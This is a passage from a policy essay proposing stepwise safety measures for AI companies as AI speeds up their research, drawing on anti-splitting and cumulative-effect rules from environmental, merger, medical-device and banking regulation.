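This schedule uses invented numbers for illustration. The share of computing power is 10% at the normal pace and rises by 20 percentage points for each whole unit of acceleration. The intervals between reports come from the formula above and are rounded to whole months.

| Acceleration factor | Risk reports | Outside review | Internal AI compute for safety research | Decisions that people must approve | Security against states |
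|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | Every 5 months | A reviewer comments on every report | 15% | Frontier training runs | Start the work |
| 1.5 | Every 4 months | The reviewer sees the data and publishes its own estimate of the factor | 20% | Also changes to how the company trains or monitors models | Fully fund and staff it |
| 2 | Every 3 months | Evaluators work inside the company | 30% | Also large experiments that AI designed | Outsiders test the unfinished system |
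| 3 | Every 2 months | An outside body must agree to each frontier training run | 50% | Also any new permission for agents | Finished |

In the 8% series, the company reaches the first row at month 6, the second at month 12, the third at month 18 and the last at month 30, so it has two years to finish the security work after starting it. If the acceleration factor grew faster, the company would have to start sooner or slow down before reaching the last row.

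The schedule is useful even when the factor is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3 at Anthropic. With a single threshold at 2, that range makes it unclear whether the company has crossed it. On this schedule, even the lower figure puts the company in the first row, so it could begin those measures while people still debated whether the later rows applied.

### Noisy readings and flickering safeguards

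Measurement errors could move a company up and down the staircase even if its true acceleration factor stays the same. Suppose that factor is 1.5 and the company measures it every two months with a standard error of 0.3, which is slightly smaller than in METR's main analysis. About half the readings will be above 1.5. If the errors are independent, the company will cross the step at 1.5 about three times a year.

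The safeguards could also cause flicker. Moving computing power to safety research slows work on capabilities, which could lower the factor from 2.05 to 1.95. If the company then moved the computing power back, the factor would rise again. Thermostats avoid the same problem by turning the heating on at one temperature and off at a higher one.

A company could likewise tighten its safeguards after a single reading above 1.5, for example, but loosen them only after three readings in a row below 1.2. If the true factor is 1.5, the chance that any given three readings will all be that low is only about 0.4%.

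The drawback of this rule is that false alarms last. If the true factor is 1.2, the company has about a 65% chance of moving up to the 1.5 row within a year, and it would then take 14 readings on average, more than two years, to move back down. That is tolerable if the higher row only requires an extra report each year, but a heavy burden if it requires moving a large share of the company's computing power. For burdensome measures, the company could wait for two high readings in a row, which would cut the chance of a false alarm within a year to about 11% but delay its response to a real rise by two months.

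The first two rows also differ by less than the standard error, so an estimate of the pace can't reliably distinguish them. This is a good reason to base the early steps on something easier to measure, as Anthropic suggests. Clymer and colleagues propose tracking how much code AI agents produce on their own, whether they can do tasks that take researchers weeks, and how helpful technical staff find them. These indicators can overstate the effect on research, but an unnecessary early step does little harm.

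### Small steps are easy to postpone

When safeguards rise in small steps, no single step looks urgent, and a company busy with a release can always delay a modest change in its approval rules for a few months. Such delays can leave its safeguards a full step behind. In the 8% series, the company reaches the first three rows at six-month intervals. If it takes every step six months late, it will be at 1.5 with the safeguards for 1.25, and at 2 with the safeguards for 1.5.

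Each step could take effect automatically 30 days after the reading that triggers it, unless the board publishes a decision to delay it, with its reasons. The company then couldn't postpone a step without saying so publicly. Work with a long lead time also needs interim deadlines, such as a date for having a budget and a named manager, because outsiders can't tell whether a two-year project is three months behind.

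Anthropic already has a weaker rule of this kind. It publishes safety goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, grades its own progress and tries not to make a goal less ambitious just because the company missed it. Anthropic describes the roadmap as a "forcing function", but says the goals are not hard commitments.

### Repeated chances to renegotiate

With four steps, a company has four chances to reconsider, each just as the next step is about to become a burden. Anthropic has already rewritten its single test several times. Changes to a series of steps could be harder to notice, because raising one threshold from 1.5 to 1.6 attracts less attention than abandoning a red line.

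A company can limit this by adopting the whole schedule at once and waiting a year before any weaker version takes effect. Stricter versions could apply immediately. The company could not then relax a step it was about to reach, though under a voluntary policy it could still change this rule too.

A stronger remedy is to have someone outside the company make the decision. The media scholar Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all, and points out that Amodei wants to slow a race his own company is winning. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Yet Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. Davidson wants a responsible outside organisation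 to sign off on any decision to improve capabilities rapidly.

An outside body could estimate the acceleration factor from the company's internal data, as METR did, without running the company's research. It could publish the number even if the evidence had to stay secret, and that number would determine which row of the schedule applied. The body would still need guaranteed access and funding that didn't depend on the company, because a reviewer who can lose access has a reason to underestimate the factor.

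Competition limits how far a company will strengthen its safeguards if its rivals don't do the same. Anthropic promises to delay development until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it has a significant lead and clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. Davidson's exceptions for less cautious rivals would have a similar effect. Raising safeguards in steps at least separates the measures that are easy to adopt alone from those that are not. More frequent reports and outside review reduce a company's lead only slightly, so it has no good competitive reason to wait for others before adopting them. Giving half of its computing power to safety research is much harder to sustain unless rivals do the same.

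Fist and colleagues think the United States may already be able to enforce limits on its own companies through the threat of legal action. But US-only limits could put those companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones. A reliable international agreement would need ways to check how each side was using its chips. One idea is to measure a data centre's power use to infer whether it is training models or running them. That would not show whether the work served safety or capabilities, and the technology is immature. In August 2026, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide were working on such methods.

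## Cumulative-effect and anti-splitting rules in other regulation

Regulators in other fields have long dealt with large changes that arrive as many small ones. Lawyers use the term segmentation for dividing a large change into parts that each fall below a regulatory limit. A company may do this deliberately, but the same result can occur without a plan, as when many landowners each drain a small piece of the same bog. The rules for such cases differ mainly in what they count and when they start and stop counting.

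| Regime | Unit | Baseline | Time window | What counts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU environmental assessment | Effects of a project, often judged by its area or length | Current state of the environment | None | Projects that are close together, similar or interacting |
| US limits on worsening air | Micrograms of a pollutant per cubic metre | Level at the area's baseline date | None | Almost all new pollution in the area |
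| US permits for changes to a plant | Tons of a pollutant per year | Two years that the company picks from the past ten | Three years, as a presumption | "Substantially related" changes |
| US medical devices | Changes to one device | Version the regulator last cleared | Until the next clearance | All changes to the device |
| EU merger control | Annual sales | First deal | Two years | Deals between the same parties |
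| US cash reports | Dollars | Zero each business day | One business day | One person's cash transactions |

### Environmental assessment in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/92/EU* (2014) requires an assessment before authorities permit a project likely to have significant environmental effects. Some kinds of project, such as motorways, always need one. For others, each country decides case by case or sets thresholds, and it must consider "cumulation with other existing and/or approved projects". An extension of an existing project can also need an assessment.

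The developer describes the current state of the environment and how it would probably change without the project. This baseline shifts with each new project because it includes the effects of earlier ones. The duty to count existing projects partly corrects for this, but it doesn't cover separate projects that haven't been approved yet, so an early project in a long series can look harmless.

#### Ireland's bogs

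In the 1990s Ireland set its thresholds for environmental assessment by size alone. A company could plant up to 70 hectares of forest, or cut peat on almost 50 hectares, without an assessment, however sensitive the site. For forests, the authorities added whatever the same applicant had planted on adjacent land in the previous three years. This stopped a company from avoiding assessment by planting 50 hectares a year on the same site, but it didn't count adjacent planting by other companies. In theory, 30 developers with 69.9 hectares each could have planted the whole Pettigo Plateau, a 2,097-hectare bog of great scientific interest, without an assessment.

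In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a country using size thresholds must also make sure that developers can't get around the law by splitting projects. Ireland did not dispute that no peat project had ever had an environmental assessment, although machines had greatly increased extraction. In the Burren, a limestone landscape rich in archaeological remains, a survey had found 59 newly cleared sites. They covered 256 hectares in total but averaged just over four hectares each, well below the 100-hectare threshold for clearing land.

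Ireland objected that the Commission had not shown that anyone had abused the thresholds. The judges answered that it did not need to, because the wording of the Irish rules already allowed harmful projects to escape assessment, and a law meant to prevent damage would make little sense if the Commission had to wait for damage before acting.

The Commission lost on one point, which concerned sheep farming. Subsidies had encouraged farmers to keep many more sheep, and the Commission said that 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland were suffering serious degradation. The CJEU agreed that sheep farming had grown in an "unrestrained fashion", but found that the Commission had not shown it to be a "project". A law that adds up projects can therefore fail to cover gradual growth that nobody undertakes as a project.

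#### The Madrid ring road

In 2005 Madrid approved rebuilding almost all of its inner ring road, the M-30. The scheme was far longer than five kilometres, the length at which regional rules required an assessment, but the city had divided it into 15 sub-projects, only one of which involved a section over that length. By some estimates the whole scheme would increase traffic by nearly 25%.

In *Ecologistas en Acción-CODA v Ayuntamiento de Madrid* (2008), the city of Madrid denied that it had meant to avoid the law. The CJEU told the Spanish court to check, regardless of the city's intentions, whether the sub-projects belonged together because of their geographical proximity, similarities and interactions.

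The ruling came too late to affect the Madrid road, which was almost complete by then, according to Transport & Environment's *Even urban road projects must have environmental assessment*. An anti-splitting rule that depends on lawsuits can set a precedent for later projects without changing the disputed one.

A project can also be split at a national border. High-voltage power lines need an assessment if they are longer than 15 kilometres. A later CJEU ruling, included in the InforMEA database, held that a country must require one for a line that crosses its border even if less than 15 kilometres of the line is on its territory.

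#### A proposal to loosen the rule

The EU may soon weaken its protection against gradual expansion. According to the European Parliament's *Speeding-up environmental assessments (Omnibus VIII on environmental legislation)*, the Commission proposed in December 2025 that a change to an existing project should need a full environmental assessment only if it involves major works with risks "similar to or greater than" those of the original project. Authorities would still screen smaller changes. The Commission wants faster permits for data centres and AI factories, among other projects.

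Suppose a mine expands ten times, and each expansion poses half the risk of the original mine. No single expansion would meet the test, but together they would add five times the original risk. A threshold based on whether any single model doubles the pace of research has the same flaw.

Paschenda (2026) points out in *Better, faster, stronger*, a paper for the campaign group ECOS, that phased expansion is normal in mining. Operators dig a pit deeper or enlarge a waste pond, and each change may fall below the threshold. Paschenda wants to keep the current test of whether a change is likely to have significant effects, and to require authorities to consider cumulative effects each time.

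A compromise text from June 2026 kept the comparison with the original project. *Call for caution* (2026), a briefing that urges governments to reject the text, adds that some ageing power plants and pipelines may never have had an assessment. In that case, their owners would compare each extension with an original project whose effects nobody had measured.

The proposal is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026) announced the national governments' negotiating position on September 30. Ireland, which holds the Council presidency, wants a deal by the end of the year, according to The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026). Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments* reports that Parliament adopted its position on November 25 by 367 votes to 268. Parliament still has to negotiate with the Council.

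### Air pollution in the United States

US law has one way of adding up all the air pollution in an area and another for adding up the changes at a single plant.

#### A budget for each area

Where the air is cleaner than national standards require, US law limits how much worse it may get. Under federal regulations (eCFR), deterioration over a "baseline concentration" must stay within an "increment". The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD) for Particulate Matter Less Than 2.5 Micrometers* (2010) sets the increments for fine particles. In most of the country, the yearly average may rise by at most 4 micrograms per cubic metre.

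For large industrial sources of fine particles, the count starts everywhere on October 20, 2010. For all other sources, it starts in each area when the first company submits a complete permit application for a large new source. EPA tried to set one national date for the whole count, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1979 that Congress had tied the baseline to that first application.

Suppose nine factories open in the same area over 20 years, and each adds 0.5 micrograms. The first eight use up the increment, so the ninth can't open unless somebody reduces pollution. It makes no difference who owns the factories, how many years apart they open, or whether anyone planned them together. The baseline never resets, and the authorities add up the pollution, so they don't have to decide which factories belong to the same project.

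EPA created a gap in this system by exempting small contributions. Under the 2010 rule, a source that added less than 0.3 micrograms to the yearly average did not have to calculate the total. Fourteen sources that each added 0.29 micrograms would have exceeded the increment, and none would have had to calculate the total. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down the exemption, after EPA conceded that it left permit authorities no discretion to require a full analysis.

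#### Related changes at one plant

An existing plant needs a demanding permit for a major modification. Under the eCFR, a project is a major modification if it causes a significant increase in emissions (40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides) and the plant's net increase is also significant. The net figure includes the plant's other increases and decreases, generally over the past five years.

Small projects don't undergo the net calculation. If a plant makes four changes that each add 30 tons of nitrogen oxides, each change is below the 40-ton threshold, so their 120-ton total triggers the calculation only if the four changes count as one project.

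EPA (2018) says it groups changes mainly to prevent companies from avoiding the permit by artificially splitting up what is reasonably a single project. It treats changes as one project if they are substantially related. As quoted in Trihydro's *EPA Clarifies Permitting Process for Projects Under New Source Review* (2018), EPA does not require a company to group changes because of their timing alone or because they all support the plant's basic purpose, and it presumes that changes three or more years apart are unrelated.

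These limits spare companies from having to treat every repair as part of a single project. But a company can space its changes three years apart to avoid having them counted together. It can also choose a favourable baseline, because most industrial plants may use their average emissions over any 24 consecutive months in the past ten years. A plant that now emits 440 tons a year, but averaged 500 during one of those periods, could raise its emissions to 539 tons and report an increase of 39.

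EPA adopted the policy in January 2009, in the last days of the Bush administration, and put it on hold under Obama. EPA's *Final Action Project Aggregation* confirms that the agency reinstated it in November 2018.

### Medical devices in the United States

Most moderate-risk medical devices reach the US market through 510(k) clearance, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. A later change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness requires a new clearance.

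2017 FDA guidance tells manufacturers to compare a changed device with the version in their most recent clearance, and to consider the cumulative effect of every change since then. Suppose a company makes five small changes to an infusion pump, and each slightly delays the alarm for a blocked tube. If the company compared each version only with the one before, it might never need a new clearance. Under the guidance, when it makes the fifth change it has to consider the total delay from all five.

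This rule has no time limit and doesn't depend on why the company made the changes one by one. But the company itself decides whether it needs a new clearance. If it decides it doesn't, it records its reasons in its own files, and the FDA may not see them until an inspection.

The baseline also resets at each clearance, and a new device can rely on an older one that relied on a still older one. In 2013 Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ancestry of a metal-on-metal hip implant that its maker, DePuy, had recalled in 2010. They found a chain of 95 devices going back more than five decades. The implant had reached the market without a clinical trial because each device in the chain seemed similar enough to earlier ones. The EU's Code of Practice has provisions meant to limit such chains for AI models.

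Since 2022, manufacturers have also been able to get planned changes approved in advance. They submit a plan describing which changes they will make and how they will test them, and a change outside the plan may need a new submission. The FDA has encouraged makers of AI-based devices to use this option because they may want to retrain a model regularly, but it works only for changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand.

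### Company mergers in the EU

Companies must notify the European Commission of a merger or takeover if their sales are large enough. The main test is met when their combined worldwide sales exceed €5 billion and at least two of them each have EU sales of more than €250 million. When a company buys part of another business, only that part's sales count on the seller's side.

If merger review depended only on the sales of the business in each deal, companies could avoid it by splitting a purchase. Suppose a large company wants to buy a business with €400 million of EU sales. If it bought the business in two halves, each half would have sales of €200 million, below the limit. The EU Merger Regulation therefore treats transactions between the same parties within two years as a single deal that takes place on the date of the last one. The second purchase brings the total to €400 million, and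 the Commission can review both halves.

The rule applies automatically, so the Commission doesn't need to prove that the companies meant to avoid a review. It is easy to apply because accountants already measure sales and contracts have dates. But the time limit is strict, so two deals 25 months apart do not count together. The rule also covers only deals between the same parties, so a company that buys 20 small competitors from 20 owners can escape it.

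In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission challenged such a series when it sued U.S. Anesthesia Partners, alleging that the company had bought more than a dozen anaesthesia practices in Texas over about a decade and used the resulting market power to raise prices. Under the US merger guidelines adopted that year, the authorities may examine a whole series of acquisitions. That approach can catch more than the EU's two-year rule, but the authorities may have to win a long court case after the market has changed.

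### Cash deposits in the United States

US banks report a customer's cash transactions when they total more than $10,000 in one business day, the threshold as of 2025. If a bank knows that two deposits of $6,000 on the same day are for the same person, it adds them together, but it starts a new total the next business day.

A separate law makes it a crime, called structuring, to divide transactions to avoid these reports. The offence has no fixed time window, so it can cover a person who deposits $9,000 a day for two weeks. But prosecutors must prove that the person was trying to avoid the reports.

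Proving intent has been a problem for rules against splitting transactions. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), a gambler who owed a casino $160,000 went from bank to bank buying cheques for less than $10,000 each. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because prosecutors had not proved that he knew it was illegal to split transactions to avoid a bank's reporting requirement. Congress removed the need to prove that knowledge the same year, but prosecutors still had to show that a person meant to avoid the report.

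Investigators then enforced the rule too broadly. The Internal Revenue Service seized money from small businesses because their deposits looked like structuring. In 2017 a Treasury watchdog reviewed a sample of these cases and found that the money came from legal sources in about nine out of ten. Congress restricted such seizures in 2019. A pattern of small deposits is weak evidence of wrongdoing, since a shop may take in about $9,000 a day.

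### The retreat from cumulative effects under NEPA

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a US law from 1970, requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major actions before they go ahead. From 1978, regulations defined a cumulative impact as the effect of an action added to those of all other past, present and reasonably foreseeable actions, whoever carried them out. The definition covered "individually minor but collectively significant" actions.

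This is the broadest rule, but it had no standard unit, baseline or time window. Agencies had to decide how far back to go and which other projects to include. Opponents could sue over anything an agency left out, so agencies wrote longer studies. The White House council that oversaw the process found that full environmental impact statements finished between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. Cumulative effects were only one part of these studies, so this average doesn't measure how much of the delay they caused.

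The first Trump administration deleted the definition in 2020, the Biden administration restored it in 2022, and the second Trump administration rescinded all of the council's NEPA regulations in 2025. In May 2025, the Supreme Court ruled that the agency reviewing an 88-mile railway in Utah did not have to study the separate oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. Agencies still have to study the reasonably foreseeable effects of the project they are reviewing.

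Repeal may not make permits faster. Paschenda, who opposes the EU's plans to shorten assessments, cites a study of 50 years of mining assessments in Canada that found no statistically significant improvement in speed under a 2012 law designed to accelerate them. A 2024 study for the European Commission found that the most common reasons for delay were shortages of staff, expertise and resources.

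Even so, NEPA's history suggests that requiring AI companies to assess cumulative change carries a risk. A duty to consider everything that contributes to the pace of research could produce a very long document and a dispute about what it left out, and the company might have developed several new models by the time it finished. The air-pollution increments have lasted longer. Congress wrote the first ones into law in 1977, and compliance with each can be checked against a number, which probably made them harder to remove than a definition in a regulation.

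### Lessons for research automation

AI policy researchers have borrowed from some of these fields. The AI Now Institute drew on environmental impact assessment in 2018 when it proposed similar assessments for algorithms that public agencies use. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute examined what regulators of advanced AI could learn from the FDA, and Egan and Heim proposed that companies renting out computing power should check their customers as banks do. The EU AI Act has a cumulative rule, a running total of training compute. None of these addresses small gains in research speed, so applying anti-splitting rules to such gains goes beyond the published proposals.

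#### A reference point and a running total

The air-pollution increment is the closest model for a cumulative assessment. A company would record its pace of progress at a fixed date and treat the distance from that pace to its threshold as a budget. With a threshold of 2, meaning twice the recorded pace, the budget is a 100% increase. In the series of nine releases that each speed up research by 8%, the company would have used 47% of the budget after the fifth release and 71% after the seventh. Gains from scaffolds and working habits would count against the same budget.

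The start date matters as much as the budget. In US air law, a company's permit application starts part of the count, so the company can't pick a convenient year after seeing the measurements. A safety framework could likewise start the count automatically, for example on the day staff first get access to an agent that can run experiments. Letting the company choose its best two years out of ten would risk the same problem as EPA's plant rule.

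A time window would be riskier, because it misses any change that is slow enough. Suppose a company releases two models a year and each speeds up research by 8%. The four releases in a two-year window would together make research 36% faster. A rule that measured only the past two years would therefore never detect a doubling, even though research would be twice as fast after four and a half years.

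#### No need to prove intent

AI developers release models and improve their tools for ordinary commercial reasons, so nobody could show that a company had released nine models instead of one to stay below a threshold. A rule that requires proof of intent, like the one against structuring, would therefore almost never apply to them. If investigators inferred bad intent from the pattern of releases alone, they would accuse companies that had done nothing unusual.

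The EU's court cases and merger rule offer a better approach, since they depend on what happened, not why. The Irish case also supports treating a safety framework as defective if its wording allows any number of small gains to pass without an assessment, even if the company has never taken advantage of that gap.

#### Tests of whether changes are related

Several regimes add up changes only after deciding which ones belong together, which would work badly for research automation. Under a test like EPA's, a company could argue that a new model, a debugging tool and a bigger computing budget are separate projects that merely support its basic purpose of AI research. The Madrid test is more suitable because it includes interactions, and a tool and a model that make each other more useful clearly interact. But measuring the total is simpler and avoids arguments about which changes belong together.

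Some of the gains are more like sheep farming in Ireland than the ring road. When researchers gradually stop checking an agent's routine work, no one proposes a project or files an application that could prompt an assessment. The change could be detected only by measuring the overall pace of research or how staff work.

#### Units that do not add up

The biggest difference is that the speed of research has no agreed unit, whereas a ton of nitrogen oxides is the same at every plant and two accountants will usually agree on a company's sales. METR's range for Anthropic is 1.1 to 2.9, which means the company could have used as little as a tenth of its budget or as much as nearly twice the whole budget.

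The contributions of AI research tools are also hard to separate. If two factories each add 0.5 micrograms, the total rises by about 1 microgram. But a scaffold might add 10% with a new model and nothing with an old one. Because its contribution depends on what else the company uses, a regulator could not just add up a fixed number for each tool.

Air regulators can also estimate what a factory will emit before anyone builds it, and refuse the permit if the total would be too high. An AI company often learns how much a tool speeds up research only after staff have used it for months. The most it can do in advance is keep part of the budget as a safety buffer.
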